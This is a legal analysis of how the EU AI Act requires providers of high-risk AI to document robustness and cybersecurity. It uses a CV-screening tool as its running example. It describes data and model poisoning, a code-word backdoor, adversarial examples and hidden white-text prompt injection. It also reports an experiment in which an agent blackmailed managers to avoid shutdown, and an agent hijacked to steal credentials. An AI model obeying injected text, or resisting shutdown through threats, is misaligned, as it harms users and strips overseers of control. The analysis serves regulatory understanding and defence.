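# What the EU AI Act's technical documentation rules require on the security of high-risk AI

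## What is a high-risk AI system, and why must its maker keep technical documentation?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The duties for AI systems depend on how much harm a given use could do, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring. Most AI systems in use are at the bottom of the scale, with few duties or none. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices. A company may sell them only if they meet a list of requirements and the company can show that they do. It shows this in a set of documents called the technical documentation.

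The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, lists the requirements for high-risk AI systems in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 of the Act covers the last three and is the reason a provider has to document security.

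### Two ways to become high-risk

A system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rule, sets two conditions, and a system must meet both. First, the AI must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI that helps steer a surgical robot is an example. The robot is a medical device, the medical devices regulation is in Annex I, and such a robot already needs an outside assessment.

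In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", narrowed this first way somewhat. A safety component is now one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. For example, a feature of the surgical robot that only fills in the operating theatre's timesheet would not count. The regulation also took machinery mostly out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products the Act still covers directly, the Commission may lift particular requirements where the product's own law already protects people at least as well.

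A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III lists sensitive uses under eight headings, including biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services. The employment heading, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications". Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is therefore high-risk. Although it cannot physically hurt anyone, it can unfairly keep people out of work, and the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

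Annex III has an exception. A listed system escapes the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four modest jobs:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it spots patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

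A tool that only converts CVs into a common file format might qualify for the exception. The exception never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as likely performance at work, so a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly would not qualify. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives "an automated job matching and ranking tool" as an example of a high-risk system. A provider who relies on the exception must still write down its reasoning before sale and register the system.

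The borderline cases are still somewhat unsettled. The Commission published draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, with worked examples, for public comment until 23 July 2026.

### Provider and deployer

"Maker" is a loose term for what the Act calls the provider, the party that must keep the technical documentation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A provider need not charge for the system or have an office in the EU. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-screening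 tool and a supermarket chain runs it on job applicants, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A chain that commissioned its own tool and put it into service under its own name would be both.

Documentation is harder when the provider has built on someone else's work. A small firm whose CV tool runs on another company's large language model did not train that model and cannot know, on its own, what went into it. The Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

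A company that turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the system's provider. Under the amended rule the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, the original company must then give the new provider adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and, where relevant, give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original company had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

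### From a broad requirement to a CE mark

The Act borrows its method from EU product safety law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, dates this method to 1985. Under it, the law sets only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to standards. For example, the law requires a toy to be safe, and engineers write a standard that specifies how strong its seams must be. The AI Act is just as broad. It requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't define that level with a number or a test.

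Harmonised standards are meant to fill the gap. The European Commission requests them, the European standards bodies write them by consensus among industry, public bodies and civil society, and the Commission assesses the result before it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Publication gives a standard its legal force. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities take the system to meet the requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof from the company to the public authorities.

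Article 40, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that fully follows a cybersecurity standard therefore gains no presumption about robustness if the standard does not cover it. A draft standard does not support the presumption, however good it is. The JRC adds that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support it either, because it contains nothing to conform to. A provider can also do without a standard and argue its case from the text of the Act. For now it has little choice. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had come out, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research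 service keeps up to date.

With or without a standard, the provider must assemble evidence of compliance. Under Article 11, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need, "in a clear and comprehensive form", to judge this themselves. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

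The next step is the conformity assessment, a check before sale that can take two routes. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own system against the requirements without an outside body. Under the other route, a *notified body*, an outside organisation designated by a member state, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns internal control to every Annex III heading except biometrics, where the provider may choose it only after applying harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added.

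If the system passes, the provider applies the CE mark to declare that it conforms. For a surgical robot, a notified body will usually have examined the evidence behind that declaration, but for a CV-screening tool, quite possibly nobody outside the company has. This is the practical reason for the documentation duty. If no outsider examines a system before sale, an authority that later has doubts must start from the provider's file, and if the file contains little detail on security, the authority may not have much else to go on.

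### When the duties begin

As of December 2026 none of these duties binds a provider yet. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus moved them to:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I.

The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards and equally late national authorities as the reason. The European Parliament timeline dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the version in the Official Journal records the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

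A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV-screening tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on the market for years with no security documentation under the Act. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

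### The attacks that the documentation has to deal with

The Act uses "robustness" for resilience to errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resilience to people who attack the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, because they study unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an adversary causes them. The paper also groups the causes of these changes by whether they act on the training data, the model itself or the input it receives in use. These groups are a convenient way to introduce the attacks in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which lists weaknesses specific to AI.

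Two of the attacks happen before the system is finished. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data. An attacker might add a few hundred doctored CVs to a screening tool's training records, all from graduates of one college and all marked "hired", so that the tool learns to favour that college. In *model poisoning*, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer builds on. A firm might download a free language model that a stranger has secretly altered to rank any CV containing a certain code word first.

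An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has designed to make a trained model err. Using one is also called model evasion. The best-known cases are images with changes too faint for a person to notice. A job applicant might try small rewordings of a CV until one raises its score, even though the qualifications it describes are the same.

*Confidentiality attacks* aim to extract information from the system. An attacker could submit thousands of invented CVs and work out from the scores whether a particular person's application was in the training data.

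The last item, *model flaws*, is odd because a flaw is not an attack. Article 15 does not explain the phrase, but it most naturally means a defect in the model that an attacker can exploit without having planted it. For example, a screening model might give high marks to any CV longer than six pages. An applicant who finds this out can exploit it without tampering with the model.

*Indirect prompt injection*, which Article 15 does not name, is an attack on systems built around language models. The attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, hoping the model will follow them. For example, a job applicant could add a line to their CV in white text on a white background, invisible to the recruiter, telling the model to rate them as an excellent match. The attack works because a language model processes its operator's instructions and the CV as one run of text and cannot reliably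 separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. The applicant only has to upload a CV, and needs no access to the training data or the company's computers.

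## How robust and secure does Article 15 require the system to be?

Article 15 sets no numerical requirements. Its first paragraph sets the general standard for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The second gives the European Commission a task related to measurement, the third requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are, the fourth covers robustness and the fifth covers cybersecurity. Recitals 74 to 77, which are among the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, accompany the article. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but a recital can't create a duty on its own.

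Article 15 has more technical substance for its length than most of the articles around it. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 single obligations, mainly by looking for words like "shall". Eight of them are in Article 15. Four raters then judged whether each obligation concerned a risk specific to AI, a process the provider must run or a document it must produce. They put six of Article 15's eight in the AI-risk group, against 27 of the 87 overall. The sorting is a bit rough, since all four raters were AI engineers or researchers from one institution, and they agreed least about the AI-risk group. Still, Article 15 seems to be mostly about what the system has to withstand, while the other articles are mostly about how a provider organises its work.

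### "Appropriate", and who decides what that is

In the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act, Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 8 makes both criteria binding by applying them to all the requirements for high-risk systems.

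The required level depends on the system's intended purpose, so a program that looks for tumours and one that sorts CVs can both be appropriately accurate with very different error rates. The level also changes over time with the state of the art. The phrase "generally acknowledged" presumably excludes a defence that one laboratory demonstrated last month, and it should also stop a provider from relying on a defence that specialists know to be broken.

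Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of attacks that a system must resist, and it lists no tests to pass. By contrast, EU law on legal metrology (the rules for measuring instruments), which Recital 74 mentions, sets a maximum permissible error for a shop's weighing scale.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". This is a weak duty with no deadline. It names accuracy and robustness but covers cybersecurity only if that counts among "any other relevant performance metrics". There is little sign of results so far. In 2025 Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck offered their legal analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, as help for benchmarks that did not yet exist. In May 2026 Schnitzer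 and colleagues expected harmonised standards and implementing acts to supply the missing detail on accuracy and robustness. A benchmark would give providers a way to measure robustness, although which metrics deserve trust is disputed, but Article 15(2) doesn't require anyone to set a pass mark.

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics to customers in the instructions for use. Article 13 extends this to robustness and cybersecurity. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the provider must disclose the levels to expect and any known or foreseeable conditions that could affect them. The provider of a CV-screening tool might declare that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of applications. A supermarket chain that buys the tool can then complain if the real figure is 80%. But the provider chose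 the metric and the number, and Article 15 does not establish that 92% is good enough.

### "Consistently", for how long?

The same sentence of Article 15(1) requires systems to perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle".

The natural way to check consistency is to measure accuracy or robustness repeatedly and see how much the results vary. Gardhouse and colleagues add that such a check inherits every weakness of the underlying metric. If agreement with recruiters is a poor measure of a good CV tool, steady agreement is too. It is also unclear how much variation the Act allows. Suppose the tool's 92% falls to 85% over two years because applicants start using job titles that were rare in the training data. The provider could cite the Act to call that normal wear, and an authority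 could cite the same sentence to call it a breach.

The meaning of "lifecycle" matters just as much to a provider's budget. The lifecycle could end when the provider sells the last copy, when it issues the last update, or when the last customer switches the system off. The provider could have to pay for years more of retraining and security fixes under the last reading than under the first.

### "As resilient as possible"

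On robustness, Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. An earlier draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required them simply to "be resilient" to these.

The change softens the requirement in one way, because no system withstands every fault. But taken literally, "as possible" is a higher bar than the "appropriate" of Article 15(1), since a provider can nearly always add one more backup. Nolte and colleagues contrast the two phrases and bring in Articles 8 and 9, which make the state of the art relevant and accept that some risk will remain. This suggests that the provider may stop when the remaining risk is acceptable, even if it could still think of something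 to add. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* reaches a similar conclusion from an older idea in safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under this test, a surgical robot might need a second, independently built model to check the first, while a CV-screening tool might not.

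Article 15(4) requires "technical and organisational measures" of some kind, but the backups and fail-safe plans it mentions are optional, because it introduces them with the word "may". Recital 75, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when something is abnormal or when it is working outside limits the provider set in advance. For example, a CV tool could stop and pass the application to a person when the CV is in a language the tool was never trained on.

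The paragraph has a special rule for systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose a CV-screening tool slightly favours graduates of one college. Recruiters follow its advice and hire more of them, the new hires enter the training data as successes, and the next version favours the college more strongly. The draft asked providers to address such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures. Lawmakers tightened this rule, although they loosened the paragraph's general one, and the final text also requires providers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

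*Distribution shift* is a well-known problem in which the inputs a system receives in use come to differ from its training data, as with the new job titles above. Schnitzer and colleagues list it among the risks that Articles 9 to 15 do not explicitly address. Article 15 probably still covers it, since Article 15(4) addresses inconsistencies in the system's surroundings and Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations".

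### Security against attackers

Article 15(5) opens with the strictest wording in the article. High-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting a vulnerability, and the requirement is not qualified by "appropriate" or "as possible". Probably no machine-learning system could meet it literally, because researchers have known how to construct adversarial examples for more than a decade.

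The rest of the paragraph makes the duty workable by requiring technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Recital 76, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise refers to a level of cybersecurity "appropriate to the risks". The paragraph also requires measures, "where appropriate", against a list of AI-specific attacks, from data poisoning to model flaws.

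The qualifier "where appropriate" lets a provider leave out a measure that does not fit its system. A firm that trains its model from scratch has no pre-trained component that could be poisoned, so it needs no defence against that. The qualifier is hard to read as permission to ignore an attack because the defence is expensive. The paragraph also lets the provider deal with an attack in more than one way, since the measures are to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" it. A provider that can't prevent indirect prompt injection can still look for signs of it and limit the damage from a successful attempt.

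The list is a minimum, because the solutions "shall include" those measures. The opening sentence therefore covers the hidden white text in a CV, even though prompt injection isn't on the list. Confidentiality attacks are on the list but don't always fit the opening sentence, since an attacker who only works out whose application was in the training data hasn't altered the system's use, outputs or performance. Recital 76 reduces this mismatch by adding attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". It also mentions the underlying computer infrastructure, so conventional cybersecurity counts too. Recital 77 provides a separate way to comply with the cybersecurity requirements alone, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

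Nolte and colleagues also notice that the robustness paragraph requires technical *and organisational* measures, while the cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical solutions. The reverse would be less surprising, since much of security is organisational, such as deciding who may edit the training data or who reads customers' reports of strange behaviour. A provider would be unwise to rely on the omission, because it can hardly detect and respond to attacks without assigning people to the job.

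### A dirty road sign and an altered one

On the reading that Nolte and colleagues give, intent separates robustness from cybersecurity: what matters is whether somebody aimed the disturbance at the system.

Camera software that reads road signs can illustrate the difference between robustness and cybersecurity, although cars have their own type-approval law and Article 15 does not bind them directly. If the software misses a stop sign because mud covers part of it, the problem is one of robustness. It becomes a cybersecurity problem when someone sticks a few small strips on the sign in a pattern designed to make the software read it as a speed limit.

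Suppose a football fan puts a club sticker on the sign and the software misreads it. The fan altered the sign on purpose and without permission, but wasn't trying to change any software's output. Article 15(5) covers "attempts" to do that, so the sticker seems to fall under the same paragraph as the mud. An engineer could reasonably put all these cases in one test, since the camera may receive almost the same image in each, but legally they fall under different paragraphs with different qualifiers.

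They also require different evidence. Mud lands more or less at random, so the error rate over a thousand photographs of dirty signs is informative. An attacker looks for the one pattern that works, and an average over random patterns is weak evidence of whether such a pattern exists.

Another difficulty is that Article 15(5) requires the attempt to come from an "unauthorised third party". Recital 76 uses "malicious", which is narrower, since a researcher who breaks into a system out of curiosity is unauthorised but perhaps not malicious. The applicant with the white text probably counts as unauthorised, because he has permission to upload a CV but not to instruct the model. It is less clear whether the term covers an applicant who repeats every phrase of the job advertisement on a careers adviser's recommendation. He is exploiting a weakness to raise his score, but every word is visible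 and may well be true. A recruiter who tricks the tool into ranking a friend first is an authorised user and arguably not a third party. Gardhouse and colleagues take the duty to cover deliberate manipulation by users as well, which is the more sensible result, but the text doesn't quite support it.

The phrase "model flaws", which Nolte and colleagues criticise as vague, makes it even harder to separate robustness from cybersecurity. A screening model that overrates long CVs has the same flaw whether an applicant exploits it knowingly or happens to write a long CV. The cautious approach is to address such a flaw under both the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs.

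### General-purpose models have a different rule

Many high-risk systems now run on a large model from another company, and the Act has separate rules for those models. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable ones, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and for their physical infrastructure.

Nolte and colleagues identify two differences between Articles 15 and 55. Article 55 requires cybersecurity but not robustness, and it calls for an "adequate" level where Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" one. The Act doesn't specify whether the two words differ in meaning. They may not, but a lawyer could argue that they do.

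The two articles also address different threats. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Article 55's cybersecurity duty as being about theft. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without its developer's safeguards. Article 15 covers how a finished system behaves when someone interferes with it. Article 55 does require adversarial testing of the model, but the purpose is to find systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons.

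A developer that protects its model's weights well may still have no duty under Article 55 to make the model ignore white text in a CV. The small firm whose CV tool runs on that model must nevertheless meet Article 15 for the whole system. To do so, it has only the information and access its contract with the developer provides, and any defences it can build around a model it can't retrain.

### Should the wording be this open?

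There is a decent case for not setting a fixed threshold in Article 15. The article applies to both surgical robots and exam-marking software, and no single number would make sense for both. A list of separate numbers for every product would be very long and would go out of date. Even the Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers passed in a hurry, took about eight months from proposal to law, and attackers adapt faster than that. Schnitzer and colleagues say this is why EU product law leaves such detail to standards. A fixed threshold could also do harm, since providers would build to the number and attackers would look for whatever it missed. Technical readers don't necessarily dislike the wording either. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, a critical paper written from an engineering perspective, found the draft of Article 15 "much clearer and closer to the expectations" of the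 people who build these systems.

The case against open wording is that it only works if somebody supplies the detail. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the definition of robustness and the provisions around it "remain insufficiently specified", and that it was unclear how much detail the standards would add. A year later, the standards for Article 15 are still unfinished. For now, each provider decides what "appropriate" means for its own product and, where internal control applies, checks its own compliance. Honest providers can't be sure they have done enough, and this uncertainty gives careless ones plenty of room to argue that they have.

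The first argument seems to explain well why the Act contains no error rate, but not why it leaves "consistently" and "lifecycle" undefined. Lawmakers could have specified when a lifecycle ends without tying the Act to a particular technology.

### An AI agent that does harm with no attacker

Article 15(5) assumes an attacker, but AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can cause harm without one. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude work as an agent inside a simulated company, with access to internal emails and a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down. It reasoned that it couldn't pursue its goal while offline, and threatened to disclose unrelated personal information from the emails unless the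 managers cancelled the plan.

If a high-risk system did something similar, Article 15(5) would not apply, because no third party tried to alter anything and nobody exploited a vulnerability. The Act would not count it as a cybersecurity failure, however serious the harm.

Robustness is the better candidate for covering an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, but Gardhouse and colleagues think such behaviour remains largely out of scope. They read Article 15(4) as mainly about technical faults, with backups and shutdown mechanisms as the remedy. Blackmail by an agent is indeed hard to describe as a "fault" when every component worked as built. For systems that change after sale, Article 15(4) deals almost exclusively with feedback loops.

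Recital 75 gives some support to a broader reading. It refers to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from a system's limitations, and to stopping a system that leaves its predetermined boundaries. An agent that threatens its managers fits that description fairly well. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves allow that the robustness duty might extend to failures that arise between interacting systems. Their example is the pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found raised margins at drivers' expense by colluding. But a recital can only help interpret the article, and a provider that wanted the narrow reading could point out that the article itself lists only errors, faults and inconsistencies.

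Article 15(5) does cover an agent when an outsider is involved, at least in principle. For example, attackers hid instructions in a website that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. Article 15(5)'s opening sentence covers this because it was an attempt by an unauthorised third party to alter a system's use. The provision's list of attacks fits less well, because it concerns tampering with data, a model or an input at a particular point, and an attacker can also lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless.

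Some cases fall in between. In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, and employees talked it into steep discounts. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a later version in its own offices, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Customers are allowed to talk to a shopkeeper, and haggling isn't obviously an attack. Running a shop is not a high-risk use, but deciding on welfare benefits would be, and applicants would have more reason to try to persuade the agent.

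Article 9 may cover what Article 15 misses. It requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, whether or not an attacker causes them. Gardhouse and colleagues call it a partial corrective. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and they doubt that it deals adequately with unforeseen behaviour that emerges in use. But Anthropic has published the blackmail experiment, so a provider that now gives an agent access to a company's email would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen similar behaviour.

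## What does Annex IV require the provider to write down about security?

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine points and uses the word "cybersecurity" once, in point 2(h), whose full text is "cybersecurity measures put in place".

Item 2(h) belongs to a point that requires "a detailed description" of the system and its development, so a bare list such as "encryption, access controls, input filter" falls short. But the words "put in place" limit the item to defences that exist. Under 2(h) alone, the provider of a CV-screening tool could describe its input filter at length without mentioning how often hidden white text gets past it, or which attacks the tool has no defence against. Any requirement to include that information would have to come from other items.

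### Items that matter for security without mentioning it

Several items about how the provider built the system also give an expert much of the material needed to judge its security.

| Point | What the provider must describe | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| 1(b) | How the system interacts with outside hardware, software and other AI systems | Attacks can enter through these connections |
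| 1(c) | Versions of relevant software and firmware, and any update requirements | Old versions may contain known flaws |
| 1(d) | The forms in which it sells the system, such as a download or an online interface | An attacker with a downloaded copy can study it without anyone noticing |
| 2(a) | Pre-trained systems and third-party tools, and how it used or changed them | Someone may have poisoned a ready-made model |
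| 2(b) | Trade-offs in the technical solutions it chose to meet the Act's requirements | It may have given up some security for accuracy or speed |
| 2(c) | How the software components feed into each other | An expert can trace how far a hidden instruction could travel |
| 2(d) | Where training data came from, and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them | Data from open sources are easier to poison |

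Together these items cover a good part of the system's *attack surface*, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or extract information from it. But they don't require the provider to analyse it. The provider of a CV tool must explain that text from an uploaded file goes to a language model. An expert will see at once that an applicant can therefore write to the model directly, but the provider doesn't have to say so. Two of the items are also loosely qualified, since the data item applies "where relevant" and 1(c) covers only "relevant" software, with no test of relevance.

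### Test records and metrics

Point 2(g) is much more detailed than 2(h). It covers the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data used in them, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" in the section of the Act that contains Article 15. Those requirements include cybersecurity. The provider must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

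A date lets an authority check whether the provider ran a test before the sale and on the version it sold. A signature identifies someone who can answer questions about the test. Because the item covers "all" test reports, a provider that commissions three attack tests can't file only the third if the tool does badly in the other two. The more natural reading is that the responsible people have to sign every report. If the item covered only signed reports, a provider could hide a bad result by leaving the report unsigned.

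Point 2(g) covers only the procedures the provider "used". If nobody at the provider ever tried to attack the tool, 2(g) alone does not require it to report any attack testing.

Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the specific system. It is uncertain whether this includes security metrics such as the *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that achieve their aim. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An applicant who gets a CV-ranking tool to put an unsuitable CV at the top has stopped it from achieving that purpose, so the attack success rate seems to be a performance metric.

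If a robustness score counts as a performance metric, point 4 is quite useful. Suppose a provider reports that its tool still scores 99% of CVs correctly after a program adds random typing errors to them. The provider would then have to explain why random errors are a good guide to how the tool handles an applicant who repeatedly rewrites a CV until its score goes up. Random errors are not a good guide to that, and an authority could object to the explanation.

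### Foreseeable risks and the risk management system

Point 3 covers the system's limitations, along with "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A foreseeable attack can be a source of risk, since the wording isn't restricted to accidents. If white text can push a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one, the provider should describe that here. Point 3 doesn't cover a competitor stealing a copy of the model, which may be a serious security failure but mainly harms the provider's business.

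Point 5 requires "a detailed description of the risk management system" under Article 9, which a provider could read in two ways. Article 9, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, describes the system as a "continuous iterative process". On a narrow reading, the provider need only describe who meets, how often, and how they score a risk, and could do so without naming any attacks.

The broader reading, under which the file also includes what the process found, fits Article 9 better. The article requires the provider to document its risk management system, which includes identifying and analysing risks. It also requires that the remaining risk be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Under this reading, a provider that knows its filter misses some hidden instructions would record the weakness, the harm it could do, and its reasons for selling the tool anyway. This item is the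 most natural place in Annex IV to disclose that a defence is imperfect.

### Point 7, while there is no security standard

Point 7 requires the provider to list the harmonised standards it has applied, in full or in part, whose references are published in the Official Journal. If it has applied none, it must give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted to meet the requirements" and list any other standards and technical specifications it used.

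Since no harmonised standard on cybersecurity exists yet, a provider that prepares its file today has to write the detailed description under point 7, without a presumption of conformity. This description is probably the most important part of the file for security, because it most directly makes the provider connect its measures to the law. While the provider can simply describe an input filter under point 2(h), under point 7 it has to explain how the filter and its other measures make the tool resilient against outsiders who try to alter its results.

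Listing other standards helps only a little. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) looked for existing frameworks that turn the Act's requirements into practical checks and found none that does so completely. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages AI, sets requirements for processes but no procedures for verifying compliance with the Act. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, gives high-level guidance that does not match EU legal duties. A provider that lists both may still have to explain for itself how it deals with white text.

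The wording of point 7 has a gap. It requires the detailed description only where the provider has applied "no such harmonised standards". Suppose the Official Journal lists the new quality management standard and a provider applies it. Read literally, point 7 would then require no detailed description, even though that standard does not cover how well the system resists attacks. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant this, so the sensible approach is to apply point 7 separately to each requirement.

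Article 17, on quality management, also closes much of the gap. Where harmonised standards "do not cover all of the relevant requirements", the provider's quality management documents must set out how it will comply by other means. Those documents are separate from the technical documentation, so an authority may have to check both.

Once a harmonised security standard exists, a provider that follows it could give only the standard's title and number under point 7. Point 2(g) would still require the test reports, which would then have to contain most of the detail.

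### What Annex IV leaves out

A security engineer reviewing a system would probably look for several things that Annex IV does not expressly require:

- a *threat model*, which sets out who might attack the system, what they want and what access they have;
- the specific attacks that the provider considered, by name;
- a *red-team test*, in which people try to break the system as real attackers would;
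- a pass mark for security tests;
- a *software bill of materials*, a full list of the software components in a product, including those from other companies.

A provider may still have to include them, because Annex IV is only a minimum. A provider could fill in every item and still breach Article 11 if the documentation does not show that the system meets Article 15.

The pass mark has the firmest legal basis. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, so the provider must set a threshold before it sees the result. But the provider chooses the number, and 2(g) mentions metrics but not thresholds. If the provider set its limit at 2% of attacks succeeding and 4% succeeded in the test, a file that reported only the 4% might satisfy the wording of 2(g), but it would not show that the system had failed.

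There is a strong case for naming attacks in the documentation as well. A provider can hardly show that it complies with Article 15(5) without going through the attacks listed there, describing its measures against those that apply and explaining why the rest do not. Indirect prompt injection isn't on the list, but it is hard to see how the provider of a tool built on a language model could demonstrate resilience without mentioning it.

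The documentation also seems to need something close to a threat model. Article 15(5) requires security measures to suit the risks, and nobody can judge whether they do without knowing which attackers the provider had in mind. Article 9 also requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but only those to health, safety and fundamental rights. Neither article prescribes the format that engineers use for threat models, so a few clear pages on who might want to manipulate the tool, and how, could be enough.

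Whether the Act requires red-team testing is more debatable. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements for high-risk systems, so the provider has to test security somehow. Buscemi and colleagues include red teaming among the checks they match to Article 15, along with stress tests and fault injection, but their sources for red teaming are a research paper and an auditors' manual. They also say that the requirements could be broken down in other ways, and that their mapping is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. The mapping is good evidence that specialists consider red teaming a sensible check, but weaker evidence that the law requires it.

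A provider could also point to Article 55, which expressly requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and argue that lawmakers would have written a similar duty for high-risk systems if they had intended one. The Act is probably best read as requiring some testing against deliberate attacks but not a human red team. A provider may therefore be able to rely on an automated set of known attacks if that suits the risks.

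The case that the Act already requires a software bill of materials is the weakest. Points 1(c), 2(a) and 2(c) will produce a partial list of components, but nothing in Article 9 or 15 clearly requires a complete one. A complete list would help an authority that learns of a flaw in a popular software library find out which products contain it, which is a good reason to add the requirement.

The Commission could fairly easily add a requirement for threat models, because Article 11(3) lets it amend Annex IV to keep up with technical progress unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The 2026 amendments changed two other annexes and added a new one, but did not change Annex IV. If an authority reads too much into the text, a provider can fairly argue that adding threat models is up to the Commission.

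### What the deployer has to know

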